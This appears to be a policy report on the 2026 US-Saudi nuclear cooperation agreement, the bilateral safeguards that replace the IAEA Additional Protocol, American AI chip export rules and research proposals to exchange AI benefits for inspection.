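An American company cannot sell a reactor or its fuel abroad until the buyer's government has a 123 agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which gives these agreements their name, sets nine non-proliferation criteria, and adopting the Additional Protocol is not one of them. The criteria do require, for example, that a partner without nuclear weapons keep all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards and get American consent before enriching or reprocessing material obtained under the agreement.

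Congress added the protocol requirement indirectly. With every 123 agreement, the president must send Congress a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the nine criteria. According to the Arms Control Association, Section 1264 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020, the annual defence law, bars the president from submitting the statement for a country that has not implemented an Additional Protocol. Without the statement, the agreement cannot go through congressional review. The president can waive the requirement by sending Congress a report that justifies doing so.

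This exception is much easier to use than the one for the nine criteria. If a president exempts an agreement from any of the nine, both houses must vote to approve it. An agreement without a protocol needs only the report, and then takes effect unless Congress votes against it. If Congress had made the protocol a tenth criterion, Trump would have needed majorities in both houses for the Saudi agreement, and might well not have won them.

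Some members of Congress had wanted a stricter rule. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to have an Additional Protocol in place and to give up enrichment and reprocessing, but it failed. As secretary of state, Rubio and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, sent Trump a memorandum on an agreement that contains neither condition. Trump had changed his position too, having told the IAEA's General Conference in 2020 that all countries should adopt the protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

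The administration submitted its report in November 2025, the same month that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House and the two governments announced a framework for nuclear cooperation. In the report, the administration proposed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the protocol. According to ThePrint, it promised additional verification in "the most sensitive areas of potential nuclear cooperation", including enrichment and reprocessing. It also presented the deal as a way to put American industry at the centre of the Saudi programme.

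In March 2026 a dozen Democratic lawmakers urged Rubio to press for the protocol. The State Department replied to Markey on 18 May that the pact required only the bilateral agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post. Under the 2020 law, Congress had received about eight months' warning before the signing, but no say in the decision. The warning had little effect, since Congress had held no public hearings on the agreement by the end of November 2026.

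### From signature to the Senate

On 16 July 2026 Trump signed the required finding that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security. Wright signed the agreement on 20 July and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on 22 July, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). Trump announced it the same day.

On 23 July Trump posted that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and Saudi Arabia did not publicly respond. Trump made this demand after dropping one about inspections that American governments had made for years. White House officials still maintain that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi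 Nuclear Deal* (2026).

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August, along with the text of the safeguards agreement, the assessment statement and two confidential letters. This began a review of 90 days "of continuous session". The foreign affairs committees have the first 30 days and the whole Congress has the remaining 60. Long recesses do not count, so the review was still running in December.

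Both houses must pass a joint resolution of disapproval to stop the agreement. House Democrats announced one on 17 September, and Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley introduced a Senate version on 15 October. On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote late that week or early the next, according to Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). No result was public by 5 December.

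The resolution is unlikely to pass both houses, because Republicans control them until January. Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in criticizing the deal, however. Senator John Barrasso warned that it could make persuading Iran to give up enrichment harder, and Senator John Kennedy said he was not comfortable with the deal. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expects the agreement to take effect later in December.

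Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to block or restrict the pact once Democrats take over Congress. A new law could make exports to Saudi Arabia depend on the protocol. Congress did something similar with the American agreement with China, holding up export licences until the president certified that China was meeting certain non-proliferation conditions. Such a law would have more force than the 2020 provision because it would delay the sale itself. But Trump could veto it too, so the new majority may get further by slowing the agreement through hearings and budgets.

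### What the bilateral safeguards agreement covers

Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Until 2024 a small quantities protocol suspended most of the usual procedures, and Saudi Arabia was slow to give it up despite repeated IAEA requests. Ordinary inspections there are therefore fairly new. The country has no power reactor yet, and its one research reactor has no fuel.

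The new bilateral agreement would add further measures to these ordinary inspections. The IAEA would carry out these measures, and much of the procedure comes from the model protocol. Saudi Arabia would send the agency a wider declaration within 180 days, update it every year and include a ten-year plan for the fuel cycle. Inspectors could arrive at short notice. The big difference from the model protocol is that the extra measures would apply only to "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia and the United States cooperate.

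| Matter | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Covered sites | The whole country |
| Notice of a visit | At least 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Environmental sampling | At particular spots on covered sites | Also at other places, to resolve a question, and over wide areas |
| Undeclared locations | No assured access; the two governments consult the IAEA | Any place the IAEA names, to resolve a question, though the state may offer other means |
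| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | No access if the research is purely Saudi | Declared, with access to resolve a question |
| Making nuclear equipment | Declared if it relates to the cooperation | Declared wherever it takes place |
| Uranium mines and ore plants | Apparently outside the agreement if Saudi Arabia runs them alone | Declared, with access at the IAEA's choice |

The text that the Arms Control Association quotes requires all enrichment, reprocessing and related research "undertaken pursuant to the Nuclear Cooperation Agreement" to take place on a covered site. It does not oblige Saudi Arabia to do all such work under the agreement. If Saudi engineers built an enrichment plant on their own, the government would have to declare it, and inspectors would visit it, under the ordinary safeguards agreement.

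A hidden centrifuge workshop with no uranium in it would escape both agreements. Saudi Arabia would have to declare the workshop only if it was connected with the American cooperation, and a government that wanted to keep it secret would not involve the Americans. If a satellite image led the IAEA to the site, the agency could only ask for a special inspection.

Inspectors might already want to see a location near al-Uyaynah. The administration's own assessment statement mentions reports of "an undeclared nuclear site" there, on which Saudi Arabia declined to comment. It also notes that Saudi Arabia denied working with China on a uranium ore processing plant. The Arms Control Association acknowledges that there is no evidence of a Saudi treaty violation, and these reports may be wrong. With a protocol in force, the IAEA could check the reports by asking to take samples at the site.

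Under the bilateral agreement, if a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the United States and Saudi Arabia promise to "immediately consult" the agency about how to resolve it. This duty is better than nothing, and American pressure might get inspectors more access. But that pressure would depend on relations between the two governments at the time, and the agency would have no right of its own to investigate further.

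Some of this could still change, because the two sides have yet to settle the implementing arrangements. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that the public text promises provisions "similar to aspects of" the protocol without explaining which aspects will differ. Menton thinks it unclear whether the IAEA could go beyond covered sites. The text sent to the IAEA makes it more likely that it could not, since The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that the text allows snap inspections only at declared sites. The agreement also provides for reimbursing the IAEA, but says only that the two governments "may contribute".

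The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work can start. In September Grossi said the text would go to the Board once the details were final. By 18 November the IAEA had a text for the Board to approve, but no approval was public by 5 December. The 123 agreement could therefore take effect before the Board approves the inspections meant to accompany it.

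### How good the substitute is

The Arms Control Association's main objection is that the bilateral agreement guards against the diversion of uranium or plutonium from known plants, when secret plants are the greater worry. According to the assessment statement, the agreement would provide "added confidence against the possible diversion of material". Iraq had already shown that watching known plants is not enough. The crown prince said in 2018 that his country did not want a bomb but would "follow suit as soon as possible" if Iran built one. A government acting on that intention might well build a secret plant instead of diverting material from a site where many Americans work.

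Richard Nephew, a former American official who worked on the Iran negotiations, is more favourable. In July, based on press reports, he thought Congress should probably seek amendments. After the text came out, he wrote *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew 2026). He calls the agreement much better than the one the press had described, but still worries about Saudi cheating and the precedent.

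Before Saudi Arabia can enrich uranium under the agreement, the two countries must complete a two-year joint study, which also covers conversion, the step that turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Nephew argues that Saudi Arabia will therefore be unable to make large amounts of this gas, some of which could otherwise supply a secret enrichment plant. This is a real safeguard, because centrifuges cannot enrich uranium without the gas. But it would not stop Saudi Arabia from also building a small conversion plant in secret, which would be as hard for the IAEA to find as the enrichment plant.

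Nephew also relies on the privileged role the agreement gives American companies. If the United States takes part in every Saudi nuclear project, it can veto the ones it dislikes, and nearly all the country's known nuclear facilities will be covered sites. The bilateral agreement would then come fairly close to matching the protocol for everything Saudi Arabia does openly.

The extent of American participation is hard to establish because the details are reportedly in the confidential letters. The public text has Saudi Arabia working with "qualified suppliers", which can include any company both governments accept. According to the Arms Control Association, reporting on one of the letters suggests that Saudi Arabia may turn to foreign companies that offer more competitive terms. Davenport also describes a Wall Street Journal report that if the joint study comes out against enrichment, Saudi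 Arabia could pursue it after ten years, alone or with another country. A plant built that way would presumably not be a covered site.

Even if the United States were Saudi Arabia's only foreign nuclear partner, the objection about secret work would stand, because a government does not invite foreign partners to a secret plant. Nephew's argument is persuasive about the misuse of American technology and of facilities that Americans help to build, but the Arms Control Association has the better case on undeclared locations.

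Grossi's position is closer to the association's than the headlines suggest. In September he called the protocol the "ideal setup" and said the IAEA would get "very, very similar" powers for sensitive activities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*. On 18 November he called the result "a very satisfactory outcome", though he was referring to "the specific agreement we have". He added that the protocol obviously provides more access and that Saudi Arabia might have one in future.

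Grossi's praise makes sense if he is comparing the substitute with ordinary safeguards alone. Saudi Arabia had resisted the protocol through more than a decade of talks with Washington, and the IAEA would now get some of the protocol's tools there. Grossi also has a personal reason to be polite. He is running for secretary-general of the United Nations and needs the United States and the other permanent members of the Security Council to support him, or at least not block him. He has not claimed that the substitute does the same job as the protocol. Without a protocol, the IAEA will still be unable to draw the broader conclusion for Saudi Arabia.

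### Whether Russia or China would have supplied instead

Supporters of the agreement argue that if the United States had insisted on the protocol, Saudi Arabia would have gone to Russia or China and accepted even less inspection. The argument is quite strong for reactors. Saudi Arabia has already invited Russian and Chinese bids, and Menton notes that other suppliers have not usually asked for the assurances the United States wants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement for reactor exports. A Russian reactor would probably have come with only ordinary inspections, so the bilateral agreement would be an improvement.

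The argument is much weaker for enrichment. Russia and China both have nuclear cooperation arrangements with Saudi Arabia, but neither has supplied it with enrichment technology. Both belong to the suppliers' group, whose guidelines discourage such a sale to a country without a protocol (the American deal may breach them if it leads to an enrichment plant). They also have commercial reasons to hold back. Rosatom, the Russian state company, likes to sell reactors together with fuel for their whole lifetime, and a customer that enriches its own uranium needs less of that fuel.

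Enrichment is also where the protocol is most useful, because centrifuges are easy to hide. The United States gave up its inspection condition for a technology that its rivals did not seem eager to sell. Competition could justify a deal for reactors and fuel with the bilateral safeguards attached, but it is a much weaker reason to offer a path to enrichment on the same terms.

The promise of exclusivity also suggests that the United States had leverage. If Saudi Arabia was willing to favour American suppliers over cheaper rivals for 30 years, it must have wanted something the rivals could not offer. American negotiators might have used that leverage to get more inspection instead of more business. They can reply that the demand for the protocol had failed for a decade, and that Joe Biden's administration had also looked for ways around the impasse. Nobody outside the talks can know whether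 Saudi Arabia would have given way.

The reactor sale itself is uncertain. The plan is to build AP1000 reactors, designed by the American company Westinghouse, in a project worth tens of billions of dollars. But the Arms Control Association expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. It also notes that George W. Bush's administration promoted the Indian agreement with similar promises, and that no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008. If Saudi Arabia bought its reactors elsewhere, the bilateral agreement might cover few sites, and the United States would have dropped the protocol requirement and gained little in return.

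### The Emirates took the protocol

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia's neighbour, accepted much stricter terms in its own 123 agreement in 2009, giving up enrichment and reprocessing and taking on the Additional Protocol. Nuclear power now provides about 25 per cent of its electricity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*. The protocol evidently did not prevent an oil-rich Gulf monarchy from building a large nuclear programme.

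Americans call the Emirati terms the "gold standard", and the phrase has confused the debate. At a press conference, Wright seemed to suggest that only two American partners had accepted the protocol. Menton points out that, of the 26 agreements the United States now has in place, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the whole gold standard, which also includes a ban on enrichment and reprocessing. The protocol alone is normal, since Washington has required it of partners since George W. Bush's presidency. The only partners without one are Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other.

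The same pattern holds beyond American partners. APLN's *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised* counts 65 states without nuclear weapons that have nuclear facilities, 55 of which have accepted the protocol. Asking Saudi Arabia to accept it was therefore a more ordinary request than asking it to renounce enrichment permanently, which very few countries have promised to do. The administration could have dropped the enrichment ban and still required the protocol, as earlier administrations did when they moved away from the gold standard with other partners.

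The Emirates probably found the protocol easier to accept because they had renounced enrichment, so inspections for secret centrifuges would be only a minor nuisance. Saudi Arabia wants the whole fuel cycle, from mining uranium to exporting fuel, so the protocol would open many more of its mines, laboratories and factories to inspection. Its crown prince has also talked publicly about matching an Iranian bomb, and wide access for inspectors would make that threat harder to carry out. This is a guess about motives. The Arms Control Association complains that the administration did not adequately explain the Saudi refusal in its assessment statement.

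The Emirates may now want better terms. Their agreement allows for revision if the United States gives a neighbour a more permissive one. They could ask for a similar path to enrichment, and Washington would find it awkward to refuse, because the Emirates accepted every condition while Saudi Arabia refused the main ones. A revision would not cancel the Emirati protocol, which is a separate agreement with the IAEA, but it would show other buyers that they can get better terms by refusing conditions.

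Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, predicts in CISAC's *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times* that other exporters will "cut deals with their friends as well" and abandon strict IAEA inspections. Menton is less sure that the Saudi model will be repeated elsewhere, because bilateral safeguards make sense only where the United States is involved in most of the buyer's programme, and Washington may find them inadequate for a country that also buys from others. That gives American officials a sound reason to refuse the next request, but it would not restrain Russia or China, which could offer a customer their own bilateral safeguards and cite the Saudi agreement as a precedent.

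## Conditions on the export of AI chips

American controls on AI chips are the closest existing example of a government giving access to AI in exchange for information about the buyer. Companies need thousands of specialised chips to train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. This gives the US government more control over the supply of chips than any single nuclear exporter has over nuclear supplies. It issued its most detailed conditions in January 2025 and dropped them four months later. The rules in force in December 2026 are mainly meant to keep computing power away from Chinese companies, and they require little disclosure from other governments.

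### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the 2025 conditions in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It then sorted countries into three groups:

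- The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, plus Macau. The existing strict controls on them stayed in place.
- All other countries, including India, Israel, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the EU's 27 members. The quantity caps applied to this middle group.

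BIS set the caps in "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The approximate chip numbers below are based on Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, which scores about 15,800.

| Route for a buyer in the middle group | Cap | In H100 chips | What BIS received in return |
|---|---|---|---|
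| Small orders | 26.9 million a year per customer | 1,700 | A certificate that the customer was under the limit |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | A licence application with a purchase order |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | Up to 1,580 million per country | 100,000 | The government's commitment to protect the chips |
| Approved company | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company and country | 40,000 rising to 320,000 | Security measures, regular reports and audits |

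So a country in the middle group could get more chips by promising and disclosing more. The approved companies' allowances did not count against the national cap, and several approved companies could operate in one country. BIS set the allowances to keep each company's clusters (large groups of linked chips) about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

Companies from the partner countries could seek a broader approval to build data centres in the middle group. Companies with this approval had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power in the partner group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

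The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough chips can copy and run. Exporting the weights of the most advanced unpublished models needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse outside the partner group. Published weights were exempt, and so was using a model over the internet.

### What an approved data centre had to disclose

Even before the diffusion rule, host governments had to give assurances. Under the scheme BIS created in October 2024 for approving foreign data centres, the host country had to promise that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The diffusion rule specified in much more detail what the company itself had to report.

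An approved company would have had to report to BIS twice a year how many advanced chips it had at each facility, including those it had bought but not yet installed. It would also have had to account for chips lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. Companies approved for a single country would have had to provide a list of their customers as well. BIS could have inspected records on site, and companies would have had to cooperate with audits of their facilities.

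BIS also wanted these single-country companies to show they could verify that the chips had stayed in the authorised country. It suggested measuring "ping times", the time a chip takes to answer a message from a secure server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by getting another device to answer in its place. The method works well for ruling out distant countries, but it does not give the chip's exact location.

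The security requirements were heavy. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards or alarm systems had to cover the site around the clock, and an outside assessor had to certify its cybersecurity every year. The company had to vet staff for links to the Chinese government or military. It also had to end its dependence on Chinese AI chips and advanced network equipment. This last requirement was about market share as much as security, because a company that complied would find it harder to switch suppliers later.

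BIS would have learned the least about what the chips were computing. A company needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the partner group, and it had to keep records of use. But the regular reports covered only chips and customers, so an official who suspected forbidden training would have had to request the records and rely on their being complete.

### How allies and India answered

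The European Commission objected on the day the Biden administration announced the rule. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. The rule gave Poland, a NATO member since 1999, the same national cap as countries with no American alliance.

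The allies had a good case. BIS said it chose the partners for their measures against diversion and for an environment in which companies would use AI to advance shared interests, but it published no test that another government could pass to join them. Assurances could double a national cap but not remove it. Turkey, which like the allies was willing to accept a good deal of inspection, had raised a similar objection to the nuclear suppliers' "subjective" criteria.

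India mostly responded by negotiating. The government's AI programme had arranged for about 18,700 processors by the end of January 2025, well below the national cap, but Indian companies were planning much larger data centres. In February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Modi promised a joint plan for building American-designed AI infrastructure in India. In a joint trade statement a year later, the two countries said they would greatly increase their trade in AI chips.

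BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, just before most companies had to start complying. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Most of the rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026. No approved company had to file the half-yearly reports, so there is no evidence of how honest or useful they would have been. The episode gave foreign governments a reason to wait, since one that had rushed to offer assurances in January would have gained nothing from them by the summer.

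### The Emirati and Saudi deals

Trump's administration turned to individual deals. In May 2025 it agreed in Abu Dhabi to support an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Press reports described a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The diffusion rule's ordinary cap was about 50,000 chips per country over three years, although approved companies could have bought more.

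In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align their security rules with American rules to prevent diversion. G42 had already made concessions. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, G42 gave security assurances to both governments, and it had been removing Chinese equipment from its systems.

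In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but published few details. The Saudi approval came the day after the crown prince's White House visit. Alper and Nellis report in Reuters that Saudi Arabia had to give government assurances to get the chips.

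Saudi Arabia accepted some American conditions on chips while refusing the Additional Protocol. These decisions are consistent because the chip conditions apply to particular data centres that Saudi Arabia wants to advertise anyway, much as the bilateral nuclear safeguards apply to sites where Americans work. Neither lets anyone search the rest of the country. The Gulf governments also wanted very large numbers of chips quickly, and in 2025 only the United States could supply them.

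Outsiders cannot read the Gulf terms, so it is hard to judge how strict they are. They may require more disclosure than the diffusion rule did. But a private arrangement does little to reassure a third country, and it gives the next buyer no standard to meet.

### Chips that report where they are

Some members of Congress want part of the evidence to come from the chips themselves. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before they are exported. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be or that someone had tampered with it.

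Nvidia opposes compulsory tracking, but in December 2025 it said it had built software that lets customers check where their chips are. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and customers can choose whether to install it. A voluntary tool can help an honest data centre find stolen equipment, but a smuggler would not install it.

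China objected before any such requirement existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American proposals for tracking and said that, according to American experts, the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

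The worry about a backdoor is reasonable, although the regulator produced no public evidence of one and the complaint suited a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. A location check reveals little by itself, but it needs software that the buyer cannot fully examine, and a later update might make that software do more. By contrast, a country hosting nuclear inspectors can see where their camera is and which way it points. Chip designers could reduce the problem by letting the buyer inspect the code and by keeping the location function separate from anything that can disable the chip.

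### The rules in December 2026

The Trump administration considered a worldwide system of its own in early 2026. According to Reuters' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (2026), officials discussed making large sales depend on investment in American data centres or on security guarantees. Alper and Nellis give the proposed steps:

- For fewer than 1,000 chips, a buyer could avoid the licence requirement if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from forming a cluster.
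- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances.
- For up to 200,000 chips, American officials might also visit the site.

The draft rule would have been the clearest exchange of chips for inspection so far. The Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March, so the proposed visits and assurances never became general requirements. An official told reporters that the discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

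In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave China a way to buy better chips by opening sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. In March, officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). The H200 has about the same processing score as the H100, so under that limit one Chinese company could have bought more computing power than the diffusion rule's basic cap allowed for all of Poland.

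The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in countries such as Malaysia and use them over the internet, even when nobody could legally ship those chips to them.

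A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that serves companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that provides them with more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s). Splitting the work among several linked data centres does not avoid the limit. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

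The same rule requires licences for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. India is not among the five, so it is now subject to neither the old cap nor the new requirement. The rule also restores licence requirements for a longer list of countries that earlier controls covered. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

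The main changes that Morrison Foerster lists do not include a general right to visit data centres or a standard promise from the host government. BIS can attach such terms to individual licences. It also carries out "end-use checks", in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether an exported item is where it should be. These visits need the host government's cooperation. A policy announced in October 2022 lets BIS penalise the buyer even if it was the government that blocked the check. BIS can put the buyer on a warning list after 60 days, and start moving it to a much stricter blacklist after another 60.

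### What the conditions reveal

| Condition | Where the chips are | Who uses them | What they compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, approved data centres (never enforced) | Half-yearly counts for each facility | Customer lists from companies approved for one country | A promise about training, with records kept by the company |
| Chip Security Act (as introduced) | Approximate location of each chip | Nothing | Nothing |
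| January 2026 rule on sales to China | The buyer named in the licence | The buyer screens remote users itself | Very little |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | Data centres that need a licence | Whether large customers have Chinese headquarters or parents | Very little |

The diffusion rule's reporting requirements were fairly close to ordinary nuclear safeguards. Like a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, an approved company would have declared what it had and explained any losses, and officials could have checked the records on site. Chips should be easier to count than uranium, because each chip is a single object, often with a serial number, while uranium powder could be taken from a fuel plant a few grams at a time.

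Someone can misuse an AI chip without moving it. The same is true of an enrichment plant, but environmental samples can expose misuse there, whereas a computation leaves no such trace in the building. Unless the operator has kept accurate logs, an inspector who counts every chip a month later cannot tell whether the chips were used to train a medical model or to help design a weapon.

The diffusion rule also shared the main weakness of ordinary safeguards. Its reports and audits covered companies that had applied for approval, so they would not have revealed a data centre built with smuggled chips. BIS had nothing like the Additional Protocol's complementary access, so it would have had to rely on intelligence, sellers' records and tips to find one.

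The two systems also differ in who does the checking. IAEA inspectors work for an international agency and must protect a state's secrets. Under the chip rules, a foreign company sends its customer list to the American government, and American companies compete for the same customers. A government might reasonably accept IAEA inspections but refuse to let its companies report to the United States, even if both revealed the same facts.

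### How much leverage the chips give

Smuggling weakens any export condition, because a buyer who dislikes the terms can try to buy smuggled chips instead. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. Such wide uncertainty gives some support to location checks.

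In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal. House Democrats are asking for records of an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to learn whether officials mishandled the investigation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

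For a government that wants a huge data centre, however, smuggling is a poor substitute for legal imports. The middle estimate of chips smuggled into all of China is less than a third of what the Emirates expected to import legally each year. Smuggled chips also come without the manufacturer's support, and a large site full of them would be hard to hide. Renting chips abroad was probably the easier way round the rules, so the November rule matters more than its technical wording suggests.

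Chinese chips are a more lasting alternative. Jeffrey Kessler, as head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Output has presumably grown since, but China's own demand is enormous, so a foreign buyer could not count on a large order soon. Alper and Nellis wrote in March 2026 that American security requirements had held up the H200 shipments to China and might persuade it not to buy at all. If it didn't buy, China would have less computing power for a while, and Huawei would have a protected market.

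Downloadable models also weaken American leverage, because a government that cannot get American models on acceptable terms can download a Chinese one for free and run it without telling anyone. The best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American systems but are good enough for most ordinary uses.

American companies are making the same choice. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The chairs' examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs called the adoption of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract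 work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

The chairs had a political reason to stress the danger, but their examples show companies choosing Chinese models even though they could buy any publicly available American model without an inspection or a government assurance. A foreign government facing intrusive conditions would have even more reason to choose a Chinese model. The recommended remedy would also reduce American leverage, since Washington cannot attach conditions to an American model that anyone can download.

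A downloaded model still needs chips to run. A ministry with a few thousand users can manage with a small cluster, perhaps one it already owns, while a country that wants to serve millions of people or train its own advanced models needs far more. American export conditions therefore most influence governments like those in the Gulf, which want very large data centres within a few years. They have much less influence on a government that mainly wants good AI for its offices, schools and hospitals. In China's case, they seem to have encouraged the government to do without American chips.

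## Proposals to exchange AI benefits for inspection

Since 2022 researchers have proposed international agreements that would go further than the American chip rules. Several take the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA as a model. States would receive AI benefits, meaning chips, computing time, models, technical help or a share of revenue. In return they would limit dangerous AI work and let others check their compliance. Governments have not adopted any of these proposals, though they now argue at the United Nations about access and oversight.

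### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked when a country that leads in a technology could share some of its discoveries to persuade a rival to stop competing. They were thinking of the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In the model, two countries repeatedly decide whether to fund AI research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both countries. One future discovery will be "transformative AI", but nobody knows which. It ends the competition, giving the country that makes it a lasting advantage and the other a lasting loss.

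A leader and a follower can avoid a race if only the leader does research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, the deal ends permanently.

In one numerical example, losing the race harms a country four times as much as winning benefits it. If the leader is two discoveries ahead, both countries prefer the deal. If it is only one ahead, the follower would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather keep its discoveries, because the follower is unlikely to catch up. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When they cut the harm from losing to a quarter of its original size, the leader refuses to share however far ahead it is. Higher stakes can therefore make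 a deal easier, since the leader shares only because it might lose.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race can fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. A follower that gets money but no knowledge falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this and refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. In some other cases, only money works.

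Stafford and Trager also tested the deal without inspection. In one version the follower can do research in secret, and in another the leader can hide its discoveries. The deal holds in both versions under some conditions, for instance if the follower expects the breakthrough to take a long time or accidents to do great damage. But a government has the strongest reason to cheat when it expects the breakthrough soon, which is the situation that worries people most, so inspection is most important then.

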